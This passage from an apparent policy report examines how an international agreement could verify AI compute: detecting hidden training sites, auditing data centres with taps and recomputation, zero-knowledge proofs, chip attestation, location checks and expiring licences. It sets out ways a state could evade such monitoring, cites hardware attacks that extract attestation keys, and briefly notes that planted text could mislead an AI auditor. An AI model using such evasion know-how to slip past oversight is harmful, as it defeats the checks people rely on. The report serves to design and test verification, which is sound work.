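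For that reason Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees wouldn't have to seek out the verifier. Inspectors could compare the answers with one another and with company documents. An engineer who can't explain where he worked for six months, or whose account differs from a colleague's, would be worth investigating. The method's obvious weakness is that the people most involved may be good liars. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might help one day, but warn that governments could abuse them.

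Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit spies and break into computer networks without the other side's consent. Fist and colleagues want American agencies to track foreign AI chips as they already track nuclear material in support of the IAEA. They expect the agencies to do much of the verification if governments reach an agreement before purpose-built technology is ready. It's hard to judge from public information how well this would work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible count. An agency may also be unable to show its evidence to the other countries in an agreement without revealing how it got it.

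A verifier also has to find undeclared computing power in time, because once a secret training run ends, the state may already have the finished weights. Servers in the Supermicro case reached China in April and May 2025, but the charges became public only in 2026. A 100-day training run could have started and finished in between. American officials did know more than the public, since they had held some shipments to the front company well before the charges.

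### Splitting a run between small sites

A state could also spread training across several small sites instead of building a large one. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast links and usually sit in one building. Newer methods let separate groups of chips work alone for many steps before combining their results over the internet.

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The chips spent 83% of their time computing, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, so training INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

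Covenant-72B, a 2026 project whose participants also trained over the internet, was considerably bigger, with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion training tokens. Training took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ run in the example, so distributed training at the scale of the example remains unproven in public. But Covenant-72B used nearly half of the 10²⁴ FLOP above which MIRI's draft would ban training altogether.

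If a training run of 10²⁶ operations lost 17% of its computing time, as INTELLECT-1 did across continents, it would need about 35,000 H100s instead of 29,000. A state could spread them across 35 buildings, each holding 1,000 chips and drawing about 1.4 MW. Each building would be too small for satellites to identify reliably, and its electricity use would not look unusual. After two years of algorithmic progress, four such buildings would be enough. A run this large might lose more time, but a government with its own fibre-optic cables would have better connections than volunteers on the internet.

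Splitting a training run across many sites wouldn't help a state evade chip accounting, because it would need more chips than if it used a single site. It would also need people to maintain every site, any of whom might report it. Parties to an agreement who worry about scattered sites would therefore do better to spend money on counting chips and protecting whistleblowers than on more satellite images.

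### What size of project each method can exclude

The table gives today's approximate limits. "Exclude" means that a thorough search that found nothing would be good evidence that no such project existed.

| Method | If nobody is hiding the site | If a capable state is hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared imagery | About 10,000 H100-equivalents on one site | 100,000 would be difficult to hide, but not impossible |
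| Electricity records | About 10,000, after inspectors have checked other heavy users | No reliable limit, since the site may have its own supply |
| Chip accounting from public sources | About a million in total | About a million in total |
| Chip accounting with factory records and physical counts | Possibly tens of thousands | Depends on how many chips went missing before the agreement |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Depends on how many people know | Most useful against projects with hundreds of staff |

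The satellite figures are based on Koopmanschap and Barten, who conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 29,000-chip project falls within that range. The estimate for better chip accounting is a judgement, because no country has yet tried such accounting on this scale.

Several methods together would be more likely to find a project than any one of them alone. If three methods each had a 40% chance of finding it, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. That is more than the one-in-three chance that made cheating unprofitable in the earlier payoff example, but less than the 90% needed if the prize were much bigger. The failures may well be related, though. A state that prepared before the agreement could set aside chips, choose loyal staff and build its own power supply, which would weaken all three methods.

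The limits of detection matter most for a halt. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, would take 100 days on about 290 H100s drawing 0.4 MW. Inspectors would have little chance of finding such a cluster through satellites or electricity records, even if nobody tried to hide it. Enforcing MIRI's ceiling would depend almost entirely on registering chips before they could disappear and on people reporting what they knew. If an agreement only had to prevent secret runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would be looking for about 290,000 chips drawing 400 MW, which would be very hard to hide in one place. But after about two years of algorithmic progress at the current rate, a project would need only 32,000 chips to achieve the same result.

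## Whether a data centre's work can be checked without seeing its secrets

After finding a data centre, a supervisor still has to learn what its chips are doing without giving a rival the operator's model weights, training methods or customers' conversations. Most technical work on verification is aimed at doing this with isolated machines that examine the secret data and report only a short verdict.

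*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya that MIRI published in 2026, explains how equipment outside the chips could check a data centre's work without exposing its secrets. It assumes that the prover, the government being inspected, is secretly breaking the rules with the help of all its companies, and that the verifier, the government inspecting it, wants to use the inspection equipment to steal the prover's secrets. Neither should have to trust a processor that the other supplied.

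The design depends on cryptographic commitments, which fix data in advance. The equipment makes them with a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters called a hash. Nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash or find other data with the same hash.

### Following one request through the system

Suppose a bank employee asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request goes to a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips that work together. Data should enter and leave the pod only through cables that the verifier can monitor.

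**Recording.** A glass splitter copies the light in the cable to a network tap, which hashes the traffic in small batches. The tap can't detect where the bank's request begins, because the cable also carries files, maintenance commands and other customers' data. It runs no hackable software and sends out only hashes. The verifier has to trust the tap to hash everything, but the prover can check the tap's output by using another splitter to copy it and comparing it with hashes calculated from its own record of the traffic.

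A rigged tap might still hide information in the timing or shape of its light pulses. The prover's equipment therefore receives the signal and sends it out again, which removes such variations. The verifier's tap gets a copy of the new signal, so it can check that the prover hasn't altered the hashes. Both sides must trust the splitters and the one-way links, but these are simple optical parts with no computing logic, and either side can take one away to examine it.

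**Committing.** Both sides store the hashes and record when they arrived. The prover keeps the original traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce that traffic exactly. It also lists what the hashes cover, for instance that hashes 4,001 to 4,060 cover the answer to the bank. The verifier can test any entry later, so it doesn't have to trust the list.

**Challenging.** Days or months afterwards, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an auditing room in the prover's building. The prover must supply the original data. If it can't, or if the data doesn't match the hashes, it fails the check. The prover has to be sure that nothing travels back along the link, and it can monitor it to confirm this.

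The room holds at least three small computer clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party vouches for the last. They come from different supply chains, so they are unlikely to have the same flaws. Each cluster reassembles the bank's request, reruns the declared model on it, and compares the result with the recorded answer. The prover takes its greatest risk at this step, because the verifier's cluster handles the real weights and contract. The prover relies on the room's isolation to keep these secret, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room may need only three server racks, so it is more practical to guard closely than a whole data centre.

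Each side also needs a computer it can trust, but fast AI chips are too complex to vet thoroughly. Cankaya therefore proposes having a small, simple device control each fast chip. The device passes on the request but withholds the recorded answer, so a compromised chip can't copy the answer and can match it only by doing the calculation.

Software checks whether the model was on an approved list and whether the use was permitted. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree on it, and both sides receive a copy. If nothing is wrong, the verdict might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If the clusters disagree, an investigation begins. A dishonest verifier could deliberately cause a disagreement to send itself one bit of information, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

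A mismatch can occur even if the prover hasn't cheated, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory and the auditing software may have bugs. The two governments would need to agree on how to trace the cause, but the draft leaves that method for others to design. Without one, a prover could hide cheating by blaming every mismatch on a malfunction, or a suspicious verifier could treat every bug as a breach of the agreement.

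The taps are also useful only if the pod has no other way to communicate. Radio signals and power lines can both carry data. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could plausibly keep such leaks below kilobits a second, but that stopping them altogether would be much harder. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 25 years. But the same leak could carry 125 characters of text a second, which might be enough to send out the written results of secret research.

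### How many checks are enough

Random checks follow the same formula as the whistleblower example. If a share *f* of the recorded segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

A segment can be anything that the machines recompute as a unit, such as one answer to a customer. The formula gives these results:

| Share of false segments | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
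|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. A verifier that examines 3,000 answers has practically the same chance of detecting falsification whether there are ten million answers or ten billion. It can also spread its checks over time. If a prover continuously falsifies 0.1% of its segments, a verifier making 100 checks a day will probably catch it within a month.

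But even a small share of a large data centre's work is a lot of computing. Suppose an operator has 200,000 H100s that run all year at 40% of their 16-bit speed. They would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so 0.1% would be 2.5 × 10²⁴, more than twice the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. To be 95% sure of catching a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would have to look for a false share of 0.04%, which takes about 7,500 checks a year, a modest number for an automated system.

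The calculation assumes that every check of a false segment exposes it. If a check catches a false segment only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. The calculation also assumes that honest segments always pass. If one in 1,000 fails by accident, 3,000 checks will raise about three false alarms, and somebody will have to investigate each one. Most importantly, sampling covers only the work that the taps recorded. The verifier needs other evidence that the chips did nothing else.

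### Getting the same answer twice

The same model can give slightly different results on different machines, which complicates recomputation. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of additions matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chips are handling together.

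Because of these differences, honest provers will fail if the verifier insists on an exact match, but if the verifier accepts small differences, a dishonest prover can hide information in them.

Verde, a system from 2025, fixes the order of the calculations and uses 32-bit arithmetic. With this method, several types of Nvidia chip gave bit-for-bit identical results. However, AI chips do 32-bit arithmetic much more slowly than the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that developers normally use.

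Cankaya would instead let the prover work as usual and record what determined the order of its calculations. The record would include the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions and how the chips divided the work. Only the number of requests in each batch changes from moment to moment, and the prover can log that as a single number. Cankaya wrote a program that used such information to reproduce the rounding of Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. The result is useful, but the program is an unoptimised demonstration and the model is small.

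Imitating one chip on another can also be slow. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating AI chips takes around 10,000 times as much computing as running them normally. At that rate, rechecking one request in a million would add 1% to the original computing, which is manageable, but rechecking one in 10,000 would double it. The auditing room could avoid this extra computing by using the prover's type of chip under the control of a simple trusted device.

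Other researchers accept some noise and measure it. A method called DiFR, published in 2025, runs a finished answer back through the declared model and tests whether the differences are too large to come from rounding. This is faster than generating the answer again because the model processes it all at once instead of word by word. The method can detect, for example, that an operator used a compressed version of the model. Another 2025 paper, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used statistics to limit how much information the party being checked could hide in the noise, and its limit was orders of magnitude lower than earlier ones. These methods are probably closer to practical use than exact recomputation, but some cheating could still go undetected.

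### Checking how a developer trained a model

Training is harder to check than inference. A pod that answers questions sends little data outside, and its cables carry readable text. In a large training run, thousands of chips continually exchange enormous tables of numbers, so the verifier must either put a boundary around the whole cluster or tap much faster internal connections.

A verifier can check a training run by recomputing parts of it. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeats the training between them to see whether it reaches the later one. Researchers have worked on this idea, known as proof-of-learning, since 2021.

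The amount of computation needed for checking depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. If a developer saves one every hour for 100 days, the run has 2,400 segments, and repeating 300 of them would take 12.5% of the original computation. Saving one every five minutes would cut this to about 1%, but the developer would have to store 28,800 copies of the weights.

A record that the verifier can reproduce might still be false, because a developer could invent a plausible history for a model it trained another way. Baker and colleagues describe tests by Choi and colleagues in 2023 that make this harder. The developer has to use verifiably random starting weights and data order. The verifier also checks whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently, as real models tend to. In some of these experiments, hardware noise was small compared with the signs of cheating.

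These results are encouraging, but the experiments were limited and nobody has proved that the tests would stop a new kind of forgery. A false history may also contain very few incorrect segments. If one in 10,000 is wrong, 300 random checks have about a 3% chance of finding it. The verifier therefore needs tests that take little computation to run on every segment, as well as full recomputation of a few. Forgery also takes computing power, so it would be harder if the verifier could account for all the chips' time.

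The biggest gap is reinforcement learning, which has become an important part of frontier training. The model generates its own training data as it learns, so the developer can't put that data in a random order beforehand. The verifier would instead have to check that the developer ran the data-generating process honestly. Baker and colleagues think this may be possible but don't report a tested method.

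### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Compute accounting compares what the chips could have done with what the prover says they did. Consider 10,000 H100s that run for a year at 40% of their 16-bit speed. They perform

10,000 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the verifier's estimate is off by 5%, about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could go unexplained. That would be tolerable under a rule that applied above 10²⁵ FLOP, at least for one site of this size. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same error could hide six forbidden runs, and the verifier would have to reduce it to 0.8% to rule out even one. The unexplained amount grows with the size of the site, and at 100,000 chips a 5% error would leave 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained.

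Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to do the accounting. One is to count the hours during which the chips were active and see how many of those hours the declared work explains:

hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on useful work. An H100's peak is about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour in 16-bit arithmetic. A declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation accounts for about 7 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. But if the developer's engineers secretly achieved 50%, they needed only 5.6 million chip-hours, and the remaining 1.4 million would be enough for another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work.

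A cautious verifier could assume 50% utilisation from the start. An honest developer that achieved only 40% could not then account for a fifth of its hours. This is a serious difficulty because utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. The verifier could help less efficient operators improve, but that would mean giving technical assistance to a rival.

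A verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips consume. Operations per unit of energy vary with the type of calculation, the chip's clock speed and its temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A verifier could correct for much of that, but the variation alone is larger than the 0.8% error that MIRI's ceiling would allow in the example. Chips often repeat calculations during training because that can be faster than storing the results. The power readings include these repeats, but the developer's count of useful operations doesn't.

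The remaining approach is to compare the detailed pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern that the declared work should produce. This could expose a job that differs from the declared one even if both use the same total amount of power. Nobody yet knows how well it would work if the party being checked deliberately imitated the expected pattern.

More precise sensors cost more and may reveal more. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole building, but measuring every chip separately may require a redesigned server. Harack and colleagues also cite research in which someone could extract data from a chip by sampling its power use 1,000 times a second, even though the chip was encrypting its work. Precise readings would therefore have to stay inside a secure system, and the verifier would see only the conclusion drawn from them.

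#### Checking that the memory is full

Running a model takes memory as well as chip time, so a verifier could fill a pod's memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If the pod returns the right pieces quickly enough, it has no room for a hidden model. Reading data from a server's own main memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds, while fetching it from another server takes 1–2 microseconds, so a slow answer would suggest that the data was stored elsewhere.

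Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's fast memory would take tens of minutes and filling its built-in drives would take hours. The pod couldn't do normal work during the test, so the test could only be run occasionally. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun experiments with wiping memory this way. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a data centre's network.

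#### Telling training from inference

A simpler question is whether chips are training a model or running one. Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector, based on Anthropic's Claude, to try to answer this. It reads a record of the chips' power use, activity, memory use, clock speed and temperature, then gives a verdict, a level of confidence and the signals that led to the verdict. In a demonstration, it classified jobs as training or inference and estimated the model's size.

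Classifying jobs from power readings would be most useful under a halt, where almost any large training job would be suspicious. It would help less under a supervised pace, since a power reading can't show which model a developer is training. Baker and colleagues regard classification as a supplement for this reason. Success on ordinary jobs is also weak evidence that the method would work against a government that disguises its work. The most important experiment would test whether a skilled team can fool the inspector.

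AI chips can also run weather forecasts and physics simulations. The operator could move this work to other kinds of chip, or let the verifier recompute samples of it. If the agreement exempted such work without checking it, the operator could use the exemption to hide a training run.

### Where the secret data would go

In an Oxford report, Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre in a neutral country. The two sides would build and guard it together, and neither could access the data inside. The prover would send its encrypted data there, the verifier would send its tests, and both would learn the results. The centre would then delete the data.

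The report gives two ways for the prover's own data centre to produce the commitments that this requires. One uses security features in some existing AI chips that let a chip sign a statement about the work it has done. The other uses special network equipment to make commitments about the traffic. Both depend on the neutral data centre, and an agreement could use them together so that a cheat would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

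The network route resembles Cankaya's design, but the secret data travels much further. In Cankaya's preferred version, the data never leaves the prover's building, even in encrypted form, which a government might find easier to accept for its most valuable models. But the government would then have to protect an auditing room in every monitored data centre against the verifier's equipment, and one failure could expose its secrets. A few neutral sites would be easier to guard and could be better protected. They would also let the verifier keep its test questions secret from the prover.

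Baker and colleagues consider placing taps closer to the chips, where they would record more of the work but have to handle far more data. A tap on a server's network connection might capture 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Tapping the links between individual chips would mean modifying some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre, which manufacturers keep proprietary. The verifier would also need a reliable way to work out from the recorded traffic which program the chips were running, and nobody has one yet. Cankaya avoids many of these problems by tapping only a pod's outside connections, but those taps would miss everything that happens within the pod.

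All these schemes have trouble with AI agents that use the internet. A tap can record what an agent sent and received, but the verifier can't recompute what happened on an outside computer or be sure that a harmless-looking message had no hidden meaning. Harack and colleagues said in 2025 their scheme can't verify such work on its own. Agents have become much more common since then, so this exception now covers a large part of what data centres do.

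Cost estimates are still rough. Cankaya thinks that governments and companies would accept a system that cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitored, and preferably less than 1%. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million. Nobody has built a complete system that could show whether these targets can be met. Harack and colleagues think that developers might design and install such equipment in as little as several months of focused effort, though a complete regime would take years.

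### Proofs that reveal nothing

Zero-knowledge proofs could make the auditing room unnecessary, because the prover would no longer have to let anyone else's computer handle its secrets. The prover would publish a mathematical proof that a particular model, whose weights it had already committed to, produced a particular answer. The verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights.

The difficulty is that making the proofs takes so much computation. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. The original calculation takes about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP, by the usual rule of two operations per weight per token. An A100 running at 40% of its rated speed would finish it in under half a second, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long. An earlier system, ZKML, needed about an hour,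 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with only 81 million weights.

This overhead matters less if only a sample of answers has to be proved. One A100 could produce about 108 proofs a day, so 100 A100s could produce nearly 11,000. If all of those proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the operator's answers broke the rules. Cankaya applies this to a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. The proofs would take only 0.05% of the fleet, but almost 5 million forbidden answers a day could still go undetected.

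If zkLLM's proving time kept rising as slowly with model size as it has so far, each proof for a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long. That is a big extrapolation, from 13 billion weights to 1.3 trillion.

These figures are for inference. A proof of training would also have to cover the calculations that adjust the weights. If proving each step also took 2,000 times as much computation as the step itself, proving every step of a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, far more than any developer could spare. A developer could prove only a sample of steps, and the verifier would still have to rule out a false history, as it would with proof-of-learning.

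Existing proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. Converting a model to whole numbers hardly affects the quality of its answers. For the 13-billion-weight model, a standard measure of prediction error rose from 6.520 to 6.528. But the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed, so it can't confirm an exact match with the traffic that a tap recorded. To confirm one, researchers would have to reproduce the chips' rounding inside the proof, which would require more computation.

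Most such systems also require the developer to publish the model's architecture, such as its number of layers. Anthropic withheld this from METR, so a company is unlikely to willingly give it to a foreign government. Guo and colleagues found a way to hide the architecture, but only for convolutional networks, a type of model common in image recognition. Even a perfect proof would cover only the work it described, so the verifier would still need taps or sensors to show that the chips had done nothing else.

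### Privacy after the audit

In most of these designs, machines would read a sample of customers' conversations even if no person did. The prover would also have to store the originals for as long as the verifier might ask for them. Keeping them for years would let better software find violations that today's software misses, but it would also create a large archive of private data that thieves or the prover's own government might want.

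Auditors can at least limit how much information leaves the archive. *Agentic Witnessing*, a 2026 paper that Cankaya discusses, describes an AI auditor that reads private files and answers each question with true, false, unsure or error. Each reply therefore reveals at most two bits. A thousand replies could still reveal 2,000 bits, so the parties would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers. Text planted in the files might also mislead the auditor.

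That risk is greatest for rules that require judgement. An automated auditor can get a clear answer by comparing a model with an approved list, but when it has to decide whether a conversation about viruses is medical research or weapons work, it will sometimes mistake one for the other. Recomputation can establish that a model gave a particular answer, but the two governments may still disagree about whether the agreement allowed it.

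### What engineers have built so far

Some of the parts are ordinary commercial products. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices to tap, timestamp and record trading traffic, and telephone companies use taps for lawful interception. But these operators generally trust their own equipment and don't have to assume that a foreign intelligence service helped make it.

Other parts exist as laboratory prototypes. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a commercial network switch to remove hidden signals from traffic, and reported that the switch kept its performance. A treaty would probably need a simpler device with its functions fixed in hardware, which nobody has made. Princeton's TrustGuard project built a small checker that repeats an untrusted processor's calculations before releasing the results. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a reprogrammable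 chip. Its design is 3,543 lines of code, short enough that mathematicians have a realistic chance of proving it correct.

Cankaya lists basic open questions about the whole system. Engineers don't know exactly what traffic enters and leaves a large AI data centre, or whether simple splitters will work reliably on its fastest cables. They also need a safe way to install the equipment and supply it with power, since a power line can carry hidden signals. The most important test would be to have a skilled team in control of a monitored pod try to run a large undeclared job and get the results out.

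## Whether AI chips can be made to report on themselves

Cankaya's taps and auditing rooms are necessary because neither government trusts the other's processors. If both trusted the AI chips, much of this equipment would be unnecessary. A chip could identify itself, report its location and software, and sign the report so that nobody could alter it without detection. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features offer the fullest view of what chips are doing and might eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. The main difficulty is that the suspected party owns the chips and may also have designed them.

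### How a chip shows what it is running

The reports rely on digital signatures. The signer signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Secure boot controls which software the chip starts with. The chip's maker signs the firmware, the basic software that operates the chip, with its private key. When the chip powers up, a small program that nobody can change after manufacture checks the signature. If the signature is invalid, the firmware doesn't load. The firmware can then check the next layer of software in the same way.

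In confidential computing, the processor reserves a protected area and encrypts any data that leaves it, so even an administrator who controls the whole server can't read the data or change the program. A hospital might use this to analyse patient records on rented chips without having to trust the cloud company's staff.

Attestation lets somebody far away confirm that these protections are working. To check a chip in Texas, a verifier in Geneva sends it a random number, which prevents the owner from reusing an old answer. The chip calculates hashes of its firmware and settings, adds the random number and signs the result with a private key that no other chip has. A certificate signed by the maker confirms that this key belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

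Nvidia already sells chips that can report on themselves. According to Nvidia, the chip's signed measurements go to an Nvidia online service, which compares them with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

Passing attestation shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware in an approved configuration, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a model. To learn that, the two sides could agree on a monitoring program that runs inside the protected area, and include the program's hash in the attestation. Lucid Computing, a start-up with about 50 staff, is building software of this kind. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models*, the software checks whether a particular model is running, or whether the chip is being used for training, and sends out only a yes or a no. Baker and colleagues still list as unsolved the basic problem of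 reliably telling what code does when its programmer has disguised it, even if the verifier can see the code and trust the system software.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

Secure boot and attestation rely on three private keys. The chip's maker holds two of them, and the third stays inside the chip.

| Private key | Who holds it | What it signs | What a cheat could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
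| Firmware key | The chip's maker | Approved firmware | Make a chip accept altered firmware |
| Certificate key | The chip's maker | Certificates for genuine chips | Certify chips that don't exist |
| Chip key | The chip itself | Measurements and location replies | Let another machine answer for the chip |

The verifier also has to trust that the chip's designer left no backdoor and that the factory built the chip as designed.

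An American verifier could reasonably accept those conditions for Nvidia chips in China, because an American company designs them and holds the maker's keys, but a Chinese verifier checking Nvidia chips in Texas could not, because the US government might order Nvidia to certify false reports. The positions are reversed for chips that Huawei designs. On-chip reports are therefore least convincing when a government has to check a rival that designs its own chips, as the United States and China would each have to do under an agreement between them.

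The chip's own key is also vulnerable. Companies sell confidential computing mainly as protection against hackers and dishonest staff, but under an agreement the suspected party would have the chips for years and could take them to a national laboratory. In autumn 2025 academic researchers published two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, on the Intel and AMD server processors that support confidential computing. Both required physical access to the server, with equipment costing about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for TEE.fail. TEE.fail extracted secret keys, including some used for attestation, and showed that these could also undermine confidential computing on Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop such physical attacks.

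That answer may be acceptable to a hospital whose cloud company guards its buildings, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the building's owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had already warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks that confidential computing can already support claims about less sensitive work on a limited scale, but that the most sensitive work needs much stronger data-centre security.

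Giving each chip its own key makes large-scale cheating slower. If the verifier noticed when two machines used the same key, a state diverting the 29,000 chips in the earlier example would have to extract a key from each one. If each extraction took a team one day, a hundred teams would need almost ten months.

### Locating a chip from the speed of its reply

A verifier can estimate a chip's location by measuring how quickly it replies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that trusted "landmark servers" at known places send the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply signed with its own key. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fibre. Since the signal has to go there and back, each millisecond allows at most 100 km between chip and server:

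maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms.

A reply within 10 ms places the chip within about 1,000 km of the server if the signal travels through optical fibre. Radio and laser signals travel about 50% faster through the air, so a cautious verifier would allow 1,500 km.

Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. The fastest possible reply over fibre takes 3 ms, but indirect cables and network equipment might raise that to 10 ms. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A 10 ms reply rules out Hainan, because even the fastest possible signal would take longer to get there and back. A 25 ms reply doesn't rule it out, but it doesn't show that the chip has been moved either, because a busy network can delay a reply from Kuala Lumpur. The verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest result, since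 delays only make a chip seem further away. Several landmark servers would narrow the area further.

This is accurate enough to show that an exported chip is probably still in Southeast Asia, but verifying an agreement would often require knowing which building a chip is in. A trusted server inside the data centre could establish that, because a round trip of 0.1 ms limits the distance to 10 km. The chip's processing time would have to be very short and predictable, and somebody would have to install and guard the server.

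Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that, according to two sources, Google's parent company Alphabet uses something similar to protect its AI chips from theft.

Location checks have three limits. If someone extracts a chip's key, a computer near the landmark server can reply in its place. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply, so the verifier learns that it is missing but not where it went. If 2% of a million registered chips didn't reply in a given week because of repairs, storage or network faults, the verifier would have 20,000 absences to explain. Finally, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. The White House says Kimi K3 was trained on chips in Thailand, and those chips could all have passed a location check.

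### Licences that run out

An expiring licence would deal with chips that don't report. Each chip would work only while it held a signed permission, valid for a set period or number of operations. To get another, its owner would have to show that the chip was in the right place and under the agreed supervision. Without a renewal, the chip would stop or slow down, so nobody would need to find it or send it a shutdown command.

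The length of the licence determines how much computing a violator can do before the chips stop. The 29,000-chip project would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

| Length of licence | Most the diverted chips could do |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30 days | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 7 days | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 day | 10²⁴ FLOP |

A monthly licence would prevent the full run, but keeping such a project within MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would require daily licences. A one-day failure of the renewal service could then shut down every lawful data centre, including any that hospitals and banks relied on. An agreement with a higher limit could use longer licences and tolerate longer failures.

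Licences could require signatures from several parties. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each could keep its own chips running even if the other objected. Licences could instead require any two of three signatures, with a neutral body holding the third key. Neither country could then renew or block a licence alone, but both would depend heavily on the neutral body whenever they disagreed. For this reason, Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, and they urge caution about verification tools that can also switch chips off.

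A simpler version of the idea has already been proposed for export control. In 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, wanted rules to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. This is a strong objection to a secret switch controlled by one company or government. An openly documented licence with several signers would be harder to abuse, but every chip would still depend on it, and one flaw could disable chips all over the world at once.

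### What American law and Nvidia now require

Foster later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists its main provisions as location verification, reports of suspected diversion and a study of further safeguards. None of these provisions would stop an unlicensed chip from starting up.

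The committee's version also has looser location requirements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it allows a year instead of 180 days, and that the Commerce Department could choose periodic on-site audits instead of signal-based checks. The law might therefore not require any change to the chips. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also objects to the word "periodic", since a smuggler who can predict an audit can prepare for it.

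By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to keep it in the final text. Congress still had to pass the whole package, as Eastland noted in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

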